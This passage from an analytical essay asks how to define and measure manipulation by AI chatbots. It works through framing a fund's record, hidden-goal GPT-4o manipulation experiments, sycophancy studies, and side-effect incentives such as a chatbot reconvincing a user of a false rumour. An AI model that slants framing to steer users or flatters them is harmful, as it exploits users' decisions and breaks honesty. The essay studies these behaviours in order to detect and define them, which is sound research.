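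Conversations make this problem worse because the alternatives multiply at each turn. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) separate the effects of an opening message, a later message, the policy that produces the messages and the whole conversation. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are randomly assigned to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange, while the troll insults the chatbot and escalates the conflict. Researchers can use the random assignment to estimate the effect of being given an uncivil chatbot, but they need further assumptions to estimate the effect of the incivility people experienced, because those people helped produce it.

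The sampled alternatives to an answer about Fund B in the tenth message of a chat also differ from user to user, because each user's earlier replies shaped what the chatbot was likely to say next. The result also depends on whether we measure the user's choice right after the message or later in the conversation. Macar and colleagues found that content they had removed from a chain of thought often came back a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until it stayed out. A chatbot that moves a sales pitch from one message to the next has the same effect on the user's decision, but we would miss it if we compared only single messages.

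Sampling also makes the verdict depend on the policy. If a model gives u1 nine times in ten and u2 otherwise, the average is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58, and u1 is only 0.02 above it. The more often a system gives the slanted answer, the more normal that answer looks, so it matters a lot which policy is sampled.

### Grouping texts by what they mean

Samples from one model tend to repeat each other, and comparing an answer with its own paraphrases reveals little about it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found this repetition in chains of thought. When the model regenerated a sentence that carried out a calculation or set up the problem, it usually produced the same content, but it more often produced something different when the sentence was about a plan or its own uncertainty. An importance score that treats all regenerated sentences alike can therefore mislead, so the paper counts only replacements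 that differ in meaning. Macar and colleagues did the same, using embeddings, which represent sentences as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together.

A further step is to sort all the texts into meaning classes, where the texts in each class convey the same thing, and compare classes instead of strings, giving each class equal weight. In the example with three extra paraphrases, u1 and its paraphrases form one class with a share of 0.60, and u2 forms another with 0.40. The average is again 0.50, and adding more paraphrases doesn't change it.

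That calculation put u1 and u2 in separate classes, although they state the same fact. If the classes followed content alone, all five sentences would be in one class, and comparing classes could never show that the chatbot picked the flattering version. If the classes were as fine as exact wording, the paraphrase problem would come back. A definition of manipulation needs classes that ignore synonyms but keep framings apart, and it isn't obvious that embeddings can draw the line there. The sentences for u1 and u2 share most of their words and describe the same ten years, so a similarity filter might well treat one as a copy of the other. (Whether paraphrases really share their content is a separate question.)

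*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed method of this kind. The method estimates what a model would have done in a different situation, given what it did in the actual one. Earlier methods did this token by token. A language model picks each token by scoring every candidate, and the randomness in its choice can be described as noise added to the scores. The earlier methods infer which noise would explain the token the model chose, then reuse that noise after changing the prompt or the model.

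Pona and colleagues object that the token-level method always makes the observed token more likely in the new situation, whatever it means there. In their example, a player in a text adventure meets a bear, and the model picks option 2, which is to hide. In a second scene the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The method makes the model more likely to choose 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious and facing the lion is reckless. When the model writes free text instead of picking an option, the method preserves some of the wording but little or none of the meaning.

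Their own method adds a variable Y that stands for the meaning of an action in its context, here whether it is cautious or brave, and works in three steps:

1. From the observed meaning (cautious, in the bear scene), infer the noise that would explain it.
2. Apply that noise in the new scene to get the probability of each meaning there.
3. Turn the meanings back into actions, by giving each action its normal probability in the new scene, adjusted for how well it fits the meaning.

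Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Options 1 and 3 are the cautious ones, and step 2 gives a 0.9 chance of a cautious action. Step 3 divides the 0.9 between options 1 and 3 in proportion to 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 0.36 and 0.54, and leaves 0.1 for option 2, facing the lion. The method needs only samples from the model, not access to its internals.

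Pona and colleagues tested the method on three small, older models. For OLMo-1B, which played text-based adventure games, they give only illustrative cases. They also altered GPT-2-XL to write women's biographies instead of men's, a change that can also alter the person's profession. When they defined meaning as profession, the most likely profession changed in 4 percent of 250 biographies under their method and in 40 percent under the token-level method. Finally, they swapped the last token of a Reddit comment for a different likely token and tracked the emotion of the continuation. Under their method, the emotion changed in 2 percent of cases for GPT-2-XL and 5 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 32 and 37 percent under the token-level method.

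The method conditions on profession or emotion, so we would expect it to keep them stable. Repeated counterfactual texts for the same case were also more similar to one another than the token-level ones were in 72 to 82 percent of comparisons, which is a less circular result. The method did worse when another language model discovered the categories than when the researchers supplied them. With discovered categories, the category of the Reddit comments changed in 27 percent of cases for GPT-2-XL and 41 percent for Llama. Pona and colleagues say that the categories should be neither too coarse nor too fine, and that for hand-made ones the balance depends on expert judgement.

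The method of Pona and colleagues helps with only half the problem of defining manipulation. They change the model's situation and ask what it would have said. Defining manipulation also requires keeping the situation fixed, changing what the model said, and asking what the listener would have done. Their method could show that a chatbot that described Fund B flatteringly would probably have described Fund C flatteringly too, but not whether the user would have bought either fund.

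### Alternatives that the context supplies

Linguists have studied a smaller version of this problem for decades. If someone says "some of the students passed", listeners usually conclude that not all of them did, because a speaker who knew that all had passed would have said so. The inference depends on a sentence the speaker didn't say, so linguists need a theory of which unsaid sentences count as alternatives.

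In the rational speech act model, a Bayesian model of conversation associated with Frank and Goodman, a listener's interpretation of a word depends on the other words the speaker could have used. Suppose a speaker wants to point out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and can use only one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". She says "blue". A literal listener would think the blue square and the blue circle equally likely. A listener who reasons about her choice notices that "circle" would have identified the blue circle unambiguously, while no single word picks out the blue square. In the simplest version of the model, the speaker chooses each true word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would get it right, and the listener concludes that she means the blue square with probability 0.60.

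That number depends on the list of expressions:

| What the speaker could have said | Probability that "blue" means the blue square |
|---|---|
| The four single words | 0.60 |
| The same, plus "blue square" | 0.43 |
| The same, plus "blue square" and "blue circle" | 0.56 |

Adding one phrase to the list reverses the listener's best guess, so a modeller who can write the list by hand has a lot of freedom over the result. (The calculation ignores the effort of saying longer phrases, which the full model can include.)

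Katzir (2007) proposed a rule to limit the list of alternatives. The alternatives to a sentence are those one can get by deleting parts of it or replacing parts with other words or with phrases already in the context, so that the result is never more complex than the original. The rule addresses what linguists call the symmetry problem. "Some of the students passed" has two more specific rivals, "all of the students passed" and "some but not all of the students passed". Listeners would contradict themselves if they concluded that both were false because the speaker said neither, since one must be true if some students passed. They usually infer that not all passed, which requires "all" to be on the list and "some but not all" to be off it. Katzir's rule allows "all", which replaces a single word, and excludes "some but not all", which is more complex than the original.

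The rule gives an awkward result for Fund B. Swapping "made" for "lost" and "8" for "2" turns u1 into u2, so u2 is on the list for u1. But u3, which contains both sentences, is longer than u1, so it is off the list unless someone has already brought up the losses. The rule therefore removes the balanced answer, which is what makes u1 look like a choice that needs justifying. The rule suits a listener working out what a speaker meant, but a judge asking whether the speaker should have said more has no reason to exclude longer answers.

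The linguistic work does help with what the user expects to hear. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to estimate how strongly the context leads people to expect a stronger word, such as "all" after "some". The more expected the stronger word was, the more often people inferred from its absence that it didn't apply. Across different pairs of words, this held robustly only when Hu and colleagues measured expectations about concepts instead of particular words, which is some support for meaning classes. The result also suggests how u1 works on an ordinary reader. If she expects a chatbot to mention serious losses, its silence suggests to her that there are none, and a chatbot that leaves them out on purpose exploits this normally reasonable inference.

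Recent work has started to generate the list automatically. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, note that researchers usually specify the alternatives by hand, sometimes to improve their model's predictions. They instead have a language model propose alternatives and a separate component evaluate them. Fixed rules then choose among them. In one of their tasks, the system has to describe a target so that a listener can tell it from similar items. It proposes descriptions, checks which other items each one also fits, and adds detail to the best ones for up to five rounds, stopping early if one fits only the target.

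Across three case studies, the language models were good at proposing alternatives. They were worse at judging them by theoretical measures, but did better on intuitive judgements. A model could probably suggest five reasonable answers about Fund B. But to compare those answers for manipulation, we also need to know how each would affect a real user, and we can't learn that from a general sense of what sounds natural.

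*PragReST* (2026) scores a model's chain of thought for this kind of reasoning. It gives one point for each of five features, including an explicit thought of the form "if the speaker meant X, they would have said Y" and an alternative wording that a different intention would have produced. An auditor could similarly ask what a chatbot would have said if it had meant only to inform the user. For u1, the natural answer is u3. This produces a short list of alternatives with a clear rationale, but choosing them already relies on an idea of honest informing, so the comparison can't be used to define honest informing.

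### Measuring how rare the effect is

The last repair drops the list and asks how unusual the effect is. Sample many replies from a reference policy and count how many move the user at least as far as the actual reply did. If *p* is the proportion that do, the amount of selection is

bits(*a*) = −log2(*p*)

If half of the samples move the user as far as the reply does, the reply scores 1 bit. If 1 sample in 256 does, it scores 8 bits, because 256 is 2⁸. Someone who could only choose among samples would need to look through about 256 of them to get this effect.

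This largely avoids the earlier problems. A better answer can exist without affecting the score, and paraphrases matter only through how often the policy produces them. The main practical difficulty is the number of samples needed. With 1,000 samples, a reply at the 8-bit level would have about four rivals, which is too few for a precise estimate. At 20 bits, finding a handful of rivals would take several million samples and a prediction of the user's response to each one.

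A high score on one reply is also weak evidence that anything selected it. A chatbot that follows the reference policy will produce a reply scoring 8 bits or more about once in 256 conversations, or roughly 3,900 times in a million. High scores become informative when they occur much more often than that. If a tenth of a chatbot's replies score 8 bits or more, something is favouring them.

A participant in an online discussion about learning human preferences proposed a similar definition. The discussion concerned a machine that describes two options to a person and asks which she prefers. Each option has many logically equivalent descriptions, from a paragraph to an encyclopedia, and some of them could push her toward either choice. The participant suggested that manipulation takes considerable optimization, so one might assume that a random description is unlikely to be manipulative. A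 stronger assumption is that a program with few computing resources, rewriting one description into another, will not produce a manipulative one for most inputs.

The participant also sketched a formal version, in which the set S of manipulative action sequences has to satisfy

Σ n^(−|x|) < ε, summed over every sequence x in S

Here n is the number of possible actions, |x| is the length of the sequence and ε is a small number. The term n^(−|x|) is the probability of producing x by choosing every action at random, so the condition requires that random behaviour rarely manipulates. This is reasonable for an agent with few possible actions, but for text it requires almost nothing. If only one 100-token string in 10^100 made sense, every sensible string of that length could be in S and the sum would still be only 10^−100. The condition needs to replace random choice with a reference policy that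 writes like a person.

Even then, someone in the same discussion doubted that typical descriptions leave people with accurate beliefs, because of human bias and poor understanding. The proposer agreed that human reasoning is often wildly inaccurate, but suggested that it would become accurate in the long run unless something destructive interfered, and that such interference was unlikely to happen by chance. Sampling from a language model can't establish this, because it is a claim about people.

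A more basic objection is that excellent explanations are rare too. Suppose 1 sample in 256 explains, correctly and clearly, that both of Fund B's losing years were very mild, and 0.70 of users then buy. If sales talk like u5 ("you will regret missing it") also raises the share who buy to 0.70, the explanation and the sales talk both score 8 bits.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows in a toy model that the amount of selection is a poor guide to its direction. The model has five possible outputs, each with a true reward and a score that stands in for it. The selection method draws n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, for every n up to 4,096. With one score, more selection first raised the true reward to about 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10 as the method settled on a single bad output. With another score, selection lowered the true reward from the start.

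One way to separate the good explanation from the sales talk is to count the samples that exploit the user at least as much, rather than those that move her at least as far. An error-free reader would respond to the explanation as real users do, so its D is zero, and many ordinary samples would match or exceed that. The explanation would no longer look unusual, though u1, with a D of 0.10, might. But this count again requires an error-free reader, whose response to the ambiguous u5 is still undefined.

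## Choosing the utterance to compare against

Even someone who had a good list of alternatives and knew how users would respond to each would still have to pick one as the reference utterance *a*0. With Fund B, that choice determines whether u1 ("made money in 8 of the last 10 years") counts as pushing users towards the fund, hardly affecting them or holding them back. After u1, 60 percent of users choose the fund, and the table compares that share with the share after each of four possible references.

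| Reference | Share choosing Fund B after it | Effect of u1 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer (u4) | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Both facts (u3) | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| A plain model's average answer | 0.58 | +0.02 |
| Sales talk (u5) | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The plain model is an imaginary chatbot with no stake in the fund. It gives u1 with probability 0.6, u3 with probability 0.3 and u5 with probability 0.1, so its average is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.58. The sales talk represents a pushy friend or broker the user might have asked instead. All four effects are correct and describe the same sentence. A fifth candidate is the user's own state before she started typing.

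### The user's state before the conversation

The user's state before the conversation is the easiest reference to measure, because each user serves as her own control. A researcher asks how likely she is to buy a fund, lets her talk to the chatbot, and asks again. The strictest version counts any significant change as manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues found earlier work on recommenders that used the word this way. They object to judging recommenders by users' starting preferences because people change anyway. That objection applies here too, and a user who asks about a fund wants her beliefs to change.

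Researchers who study side effects have worked out what goes wrong when a system is trained against such a reference. A side effect is an unwanted change that a system makes while doing its task, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the system's reward that grows with how far the world has moved from a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause.

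They demonstrate this in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to reach a certain square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this penalty takes the dish off the belt, which they call interference. A chatbot penalized for every departure from the user's starting beliefs would similarly have a reason to stop her from reading the fund's annual report halfway through the chat.

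### Silence or refusal

Comparing an utterance with silence excludes the changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues call the equivalent the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

But the inaction baseline creates a different bad incentive, which they call offsetting. In their second toy environment, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off. After that, the intact vase differs from the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks, so the agent keeps getting a penalty until it puts the vase back on the belt. A chatbot could have the same incentive with a user who is about to buy Fund B because of a false rumour. It gets a reward for correcting the rumour,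 but she would have bought the fund if it had stayed silent. It therefore gets a penalty for every later message in which she still doesn't want the fund, which gives it a reason to convince her of the rumour again.

Their remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent then receives the penalty for each change only once, at the same time as the reward. This comparison alone would miss delayed effects, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt is still whole one step later. So they run both versions of the world forward, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compare the futures.

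For a chatbot, that would mean predicting what the user would do if the conversation stopped now and what she would have done if it had stopped one message earlier. The penalties add up over a conversation, whereas a pass-or-fail rule applied to each message separately would miss small effects that accumulate. If the rule flags only messages that move users by 0.05 or more, ten messages that each move them by 0.02 will all pass, although together they move users by 0.20.

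Krakovna and colleagues assume the agent has an action that does nothing, with the same effect as switching it off for a step. This makes sense for an agent on a grid, but getting no reply to a question affects the person who asked it. She may think the service is broken, her question was improper, or the chatbot knows something bad about the fund. The gap between the 45 percent who buy after no answer and the 50 percent who buy after both facts could therefore come from the silence itself, not only from fears users already had.

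A refusal can be an even more misleading comparison. Suppose the chatbot says it isn't allowed to discuss Fund B, and only 30 percent of users then buy. The effect of u1 measured against this refusal doubles to +0.30, although neither u1 nor its readers have changed. A developer could make all of a chatbot's answers look better or worse by rewording its refusals.

Silence is not neutral between people either when one owes the other something. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action. In one of its examples, a doctor does not give a treatment that clinical guidelines require, and the patient dies. The natural default is to give the treatment, so doing nothing was harmful. In another, a bystander with no duty of care also gives no treatment. The natural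 default for him is to do nothing, so by this definition he did no harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, find the same dependence in tipping. A customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, where the waiter's income depends on tips, but not in European countries where no one expects a tip. A chatbot that offers to answer questions about money is closer to the doctor than to the bystander, and its users expect a reply much as the American waiter expects a tip. Silence therefore lets the user down. A chatbot that earned commission from a rival fund could deliberately stay silent whenever someone asked about Fund B, and a definition with silence as its reference would count the effect of this as zero.

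### A neutral statement of the facts

The balanced answer u3 avoids this problem because it answers the question. Compared with u3, u1 has an effect equal to its exploitation D, but only because users in the example buy at the error-free rate after hearing both facts. If users gave too much weight to the first fact they heard, and 53 percent bought after u3, the effect of u1 would fall to +0.07 while its exploitation stayed at +0.10.

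Someone also has to decide which facts the neutral statement includes. The chatbot could mention the fund's fees, the size of its losses or the record of cheaper funds, and each addition would change the share of people who buy. If both losing years were disastrous, u3 would be misleading, because it counts years and leaves out amounts. Choosing the neutral statement therefore requires a judgment about what a fair answer would contain, as does asking what an honest speaker would have said. In many cases that judgment is easy and people will agree on it.

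Experimenters also need a neutral comparison, and Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a chatbot as theirs in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to discuss either purchases or emotional problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each participant worked through three invented situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker, with four options each. One option was designed to be best for the user, and the other three were designed to be harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

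The neutral version was told to give unbiased help and act for the user's benefit. The manipulative version had a hidden target among the harmful options and was told it would earn 100 points for getting the user to choose the target, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third version had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants' preferences changed for the worse or the better.

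| Change in the participant's choice | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases, for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems, for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems, for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(For purchases, the abstract gives 35.8 percent for the neutral version and 62.3 percent for the manipulative one instead of 28.3 and 61.4. The figures in the table come from the results section, and they fit the overall rate of 49.4 percent that Sabour and colleagues report for all three groups together.)

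If participants' earlier ratings were the reference, the neutral chatbot would be counted as worsening more than a quarter of purchase decisions. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the manipulative one raised the rate of bad changes by 33 percentage points for purchases and by about 30 for emotional problems. Some of the bad changes in the neutral group may be noise, because moving from one harmful option to another also counted as a change for the worse. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the model's own biases, present even without a hidden goal, are another cause, and they acknowledge that a truly neutral system is hard to create.

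The neutral version was also designed to help people, not just state facts, and nearly a third of purchase decisions improved after people talked to it. The 33 points are therefore the difference between a bad adviser and a fairly good one. No group rated the options twice without talking to a chatbot in between, so the experiment can't show how much worse off the manipulative version left people than no conversation would have. The experiment is still good evidence that the hidden goal mattered, since all three versions ran on the same model and people were randomly assigned to them.

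### An ordinary model's average answer

Another option is to compare a chatbot's answer with the answers people normally get from chatbots, which one can estimate by sampling. This suits an auditor who suspects that a company has tampered with its chatbot, because she can sample the same model without the company's instructions and look for a difference.

But a slanted answer looks normal when the sampled policy gives it often, and here the plain model's users already buy at 8 points above the error-free rate. Comparing chatbots can't reveal a slant they share. The reference also changes as models change. If next year's plain model gives u1 half the time and u5 the other half, its average will be 0.65 and the effect of u1 will be −0.05, so u1 will count as a slight push away from the fund instead of a slight push towards it.

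All of these references share a more general flaw. The reference action always has an effect of zero, since E(*a*0) = P(choice | *a*0) − P(choice | *a*0). If a company got its standard sales script accepted as the reference, the definition would not classify the script as manipulative, however misleading it was.

### Default actions in definitions of harm

Beckers and colleagues use an example to object to Richens and colleagues' measure of harm. A doctor prescribes the medicine that the guidelines recommend, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her original illness. The doctor clearly harmed her, though by accident. But if following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero, because the doctor did exactly that.

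Their own definition replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms her if she ends up below this level and taking the action instead of some alternative caused her to be worse off. The default utility doesn't have to be the utility of any particular action, so no action is exempt. The same idea works for Fund B if we choose a benchmark share of buyers instead of a benchmark utterance. The error-free reader's share of 0.50 is one such benchmark, and it stays the same even if every chatbot says u1.

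Richens and colleagues reply that the allergy case only shows that the default depends on the question. Someone who asks whether the medicine harmed the patient wants to know how the patient would have fared without it, so the default should be no treatment. With that default, the harm is above zero. They give no general method for finding the default and consider the freedom to choose it an advantage. This is reasonable for a doctor who can state the comparison she has in mind, but a regulator and a company that want different defaults will reach different verdicts.

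They also attack the part of the rival definition that considers alternatives. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if left untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive. Richens and colleagues measure harm as

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

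where the maximum stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills one patient in ten who would otherwise have lived, because half would have survived untreated and it kills a fifth of those. But a numerical version of the definition by Beckers and colleagues implies that treatment 1 is harmful too, since some of the patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2. In simple cases, Richens and colleagues argue, the rival approach amounts to trying every possible default action and keeping the largest harm.

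With two treatments, this may merely be strict, but with open-ended text it brings back the problem that a better answer nearly always exists. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is hard to compute, but they expect the relevant models to have only a few variables with a few possible values, and a chatbot has far more possible replies than that. Dropping the default action therefore removes the exemption for *a*0 but makes the choice of alternatives matter more.

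In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a default action to train systems rather than to judge them. They call some parts of the world delicate, such as a person's political beliefs, because it is hard to say what we want there and easy for a motivated system to do damage. During training, they calculate the reward as if the delicate part had its "natural" distribution, the one it would have had if the system had taken the default action.

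Suppose the chatbot earns commission on Fund B, and the user's beliefs are the delicate part. The reward for u1 is then the commission u1 would have earned if her beliefs had been those she would hold after *a*0. Since u1 sells the fund only by changing her beliefs, it earns no more than u2 or u3, and the chatbot gains nothing by flattering the fund. The choice of *a*0 hardly matters here because it doesn't change which answer is best. Every answer earns commission at a rate of 0.45 if *a*0 is silence, and 0.50 if it is both facts.

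This method also gives the chatbot no credit for a good explanation, which likewise works by changing what the user believes. And a chatbot that is indifferent between u3 and u5 may still say u5. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a system trained this way can still affect the delicate part as a side effect, and that the method is safe only if such undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. Carroll and colleagues add that it is hard to say which aspects of a person belong in the delicate part. For example, a user who asks for financial advice wants the chatbot to change some of her beliefs and leave others alone.

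### What the user would otherwise have consulted

Without a chatbot, most users would have asked a friend, searched the web or done something else with their time, rather than sat in silence or read a balanced fact sheet. In mid-2026, the persuasion researcher Tappin argued in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that what people would otherwise have done is the right comparison for anyone who wants to know how chatbots affect individuals and society. He thinks no comparison is inherently more correct than another. But the choice can change an effect's size and even reverse its sign, and headlines and policies often ignore it.

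His clearest evidence is about loneliness. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, and it did not fall in the other two. So the chatbot looks helpful compared with YouTube or solitude, but no better than a stranger. In a later experiment, people who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week reported less loneliness on most days than people who didn't. In another, GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal.

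Tappin notes that nobody in these experiments spent the time with friends or family, and suggests that a chatbot might look harmful by comparison. This is a guess, but the result for the stranger makes it plausible. He also criticises the researchers for dropping some participants based on answers they gave after the conversation, which can bias the results.

His other examples are mostly about weak comparisons. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental illness, found that symptoms improved over four weeks compared with a control group on a waiting list. Research suggests that being on a waiting list may make people worse, because they know that help exists and they aren't getting it. If so, the waiting list affected the control group, as silence after a question affects the person who asked, and part of the measured benefit comes from that group getting worse.

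In a study of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right, and less inclined to apologise, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. But in one experiment, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to consider the user's actions unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and few people confide in someone who starts from that view. The study also reported that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. A loyal spouse might have endorsed the user's actions more often than the chatbots did.

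The measured effect also depends on the comparison when chatbots supply information or try to persuade. In two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT had more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but not noticeably more accurate ones than people who searched the internet. Comparisons with material written by scientific experts gave mixed results. Chatbots instructed to persuade had large effects compared with no persuasion, smaller effects compared with a persuasive text, and no clear advantage over video advertisements. Control material can also hide part of an effect if it favours one side, as the information cards in Google DeepMind's studies did.

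Tappin's argument is convincing as a rule for measuring benefit and harm, but it works less well for manipulation. If a broker would otherwise have given the user the sales talk u5, the chatbot's u1 has an effect of −0.10, so by this measure the chatbot protected her, even though it used a flattering frame and D(u1) is still +0.10. For another user, whose sister is a careful accountant and would have told her both facts, the same u1 is a push of +0.10 towards the fund. The verdict then depends on who would otherwise have advised the user, which the chatbot usually can't know.

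This reference also weakens over time. Tappin observes that once nearly everybody uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy with one too. Likewise, if brokers, friends and search engines all come to repeat what chatbots say about Fund B, then "what she would otherwise have heard" becomes u1 again, and the effect of u1 falls to zero. Tappin separates the quality of persuasion from its size. He says a chatbot that changes people's votes with accurate evidence and reasonable arguments is not obviously harmful, but accepts that chatbots built to persuade often fall short of this, as do political advertisements.

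### The decision a person would not otherwise have taken

The European Union's AI Act already includes a comparison of this kind. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems whose manipulative or deceptive techniques cause a person to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to Tappin, the ban can apply without any intent.

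Tappin found no explanation in the Act or its accompanying guidelines of what "otherwise" refers to. He lists three possibilities: no AI at all, a different version of the same AI, and the other sources of information or company the person might have turned to. These correspond roughly to silence, a plain model and the pushy broker. As of mid-2026 he knew of no major enforcement case, and he expects the first ones to influence what counts as manipulation under the Act.

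So far the comparisons have been between shares of users, but the article is also about individual people's decisions. Suppose a hundred users hear u1 and 60 buy Fund B, whereas 45 would have bought it after silence. At least 15 of the 60 buyers must then be people who would have stayed out after silence. The number could be as high as 55, which is everyone who would have stayed out after silence, because u1 might also have put off users who would otherwise have bought. The same reasoning gives a range for each reference.

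| Reference | Buyers out of 100 after it | Of the 60 buyers after u1, those who would not otherwise have bought |
|---|---|---|
| No answer (u4) | 45 | 15 to 55 |
| Both facts (u3) | 50 | 10 to 50 |
| A plain model's average answer | 58 | 2 to 42 |
| Sales talk (u5) | 70 | 0 to 30 |

Experiments that randomly assign users to different answers can measure the shares but can't narrow these ranges, because each person can hear only one answer first. Richens and colleagues make the general point that such questions need a causal model of how each person would have responded, not just outcome statistics. Suppose a court asked whether a particular buyer would more likely than not have stayed out. Compared with silence, the probability is between 25 and 92 percent, which doesn't settle the matter. In the table, only the comparison with the sales talk gives a clear answer. The probability there is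 at most 50 percent, so the court would side with the chatbot, and a company would prefer that comparison for this reason.

The law may not depend on this alone. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which also required the technique to work "by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision". Sound evidence about Fund B would not meet that condition, however many people it led to buy, because the condition concerns how the influence works. Franklin and colleagues propose that an informed decision has four components: the person understands the matter, has accurate information, is free from manipulation, and understands the AI's influence on her.

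Including freedom from manipulation makes the test circular, since manipulation is what we were trying to identify. The other three are more useful. A user who hears u1 has accurate information and probably understands it, but she is unlikely to realise that the same record, described by its losses, would have put her off. So u1 might impair her decision regardless of what she would otherwise have heard. But this conclusion depends on treating u1 and u2 as two descriptions of the same fact.

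## Separating what is said from how it is said

The exploitation figure for u1, D = +0.10, depends on the same assumption, that u1 ("made money in 8 of the last 10 years") and u2 ("lost money in 2") describe the same fact. Because of that assumption, the share of error-free readers who buy Fund B was 0.50 after either sentence. If an error-free reader can learn something about the fund from the choice of wording, she should respond to that too, and 0.50 is the wrong number. Calculating D therefore requires deciding which parts of an utterance should affect an error-free reader.

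Economists have mostly made this division by assumption. In standard choice theory, a person picks one option from a set A. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a frame f, which is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as which option is marked as the default. Their "extended choice function" gives the person's choice for every pair of A and f.

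Suppose a user would buy Fund B after u1 but not after u2. An economist who records only the options sees her sometimes buy and sometimes refuse, as if she were indifferent. Salant and Rubinstein argue that leaving out the frame loses information that economic models need. Bernheim and Rangel use a similar variable, which they call ancillary conditions. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* groups the two approaches together because in both the frame comes from outside the person choosing.

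*Contracts with Framing* (Salant and Siegel, 2018) presents a model of selling in which frames are "payoff-irrelevant inputs" that buyers encounter only at the point of sale. Salant and Siegel expect a frame's effect to fade once the buyer leaves the shop. This suggests a rough test: ask buyers of Fund B a week later whether they still want it. But people also forget sound evidence, so a change of mind would not prove that the wording had misled them.

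In all of these models, the modeller decides what counts as a frame. That is reasonable for a product's position on a shelf, but much less obviously so for a sentence, which usually mixes information with wording.

### A model with framing and evidence

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, built a model that contains both parts and applied it to text. It extends Bayesian persuasion, a standard model in economics in which an informed sender decides what to reveal to a receiver who updates his beliefs rationally. The sender might be a clothing brand and the receiver a shopper. The model works as follows:

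1. The sender chooses a framing c, such as a slogan for a whole line of clothes. It gives the receiver a prior belief μc about the unknown state of the world, such as how durable a jacket is.
2. The sender also commits to a signaling scheme π(s | ω), which is the probability of sending signal s when the state is ω. The brand might discount its less durable jackets more often.
3. Nature draws the state from the true distribution μ0. The sender sees the state, but the receiver does not.
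4. The receiver sees the framing and the signal, and updates μc by Bayes' rule.
5. He takes the action with the highest expected payoff given his new belief.

The update in step 4 is

μc(ω | s) = μc(ω) π(s | ω) / Σ μc(ω′) π(s | ω′)

where the sum runs over all the states ω′. The sender cannot control which belief a framing produces. Dütting and colleagues attribute that to personal and social norms, and it need not follow Bayes' rule. The sender's own expected payoff is an average over the true distribution μ0, because the slogan changes what shoppers believe about the jackets and leaves the jackets as they were.

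This is the division that the template needs. An error-free reader would ignore c, start from μ0 and update on s, so D is the difference between what the receiver does with μc as his starting belief and what he would do with μ0. (Dütting and colleagues don't calculate this.)

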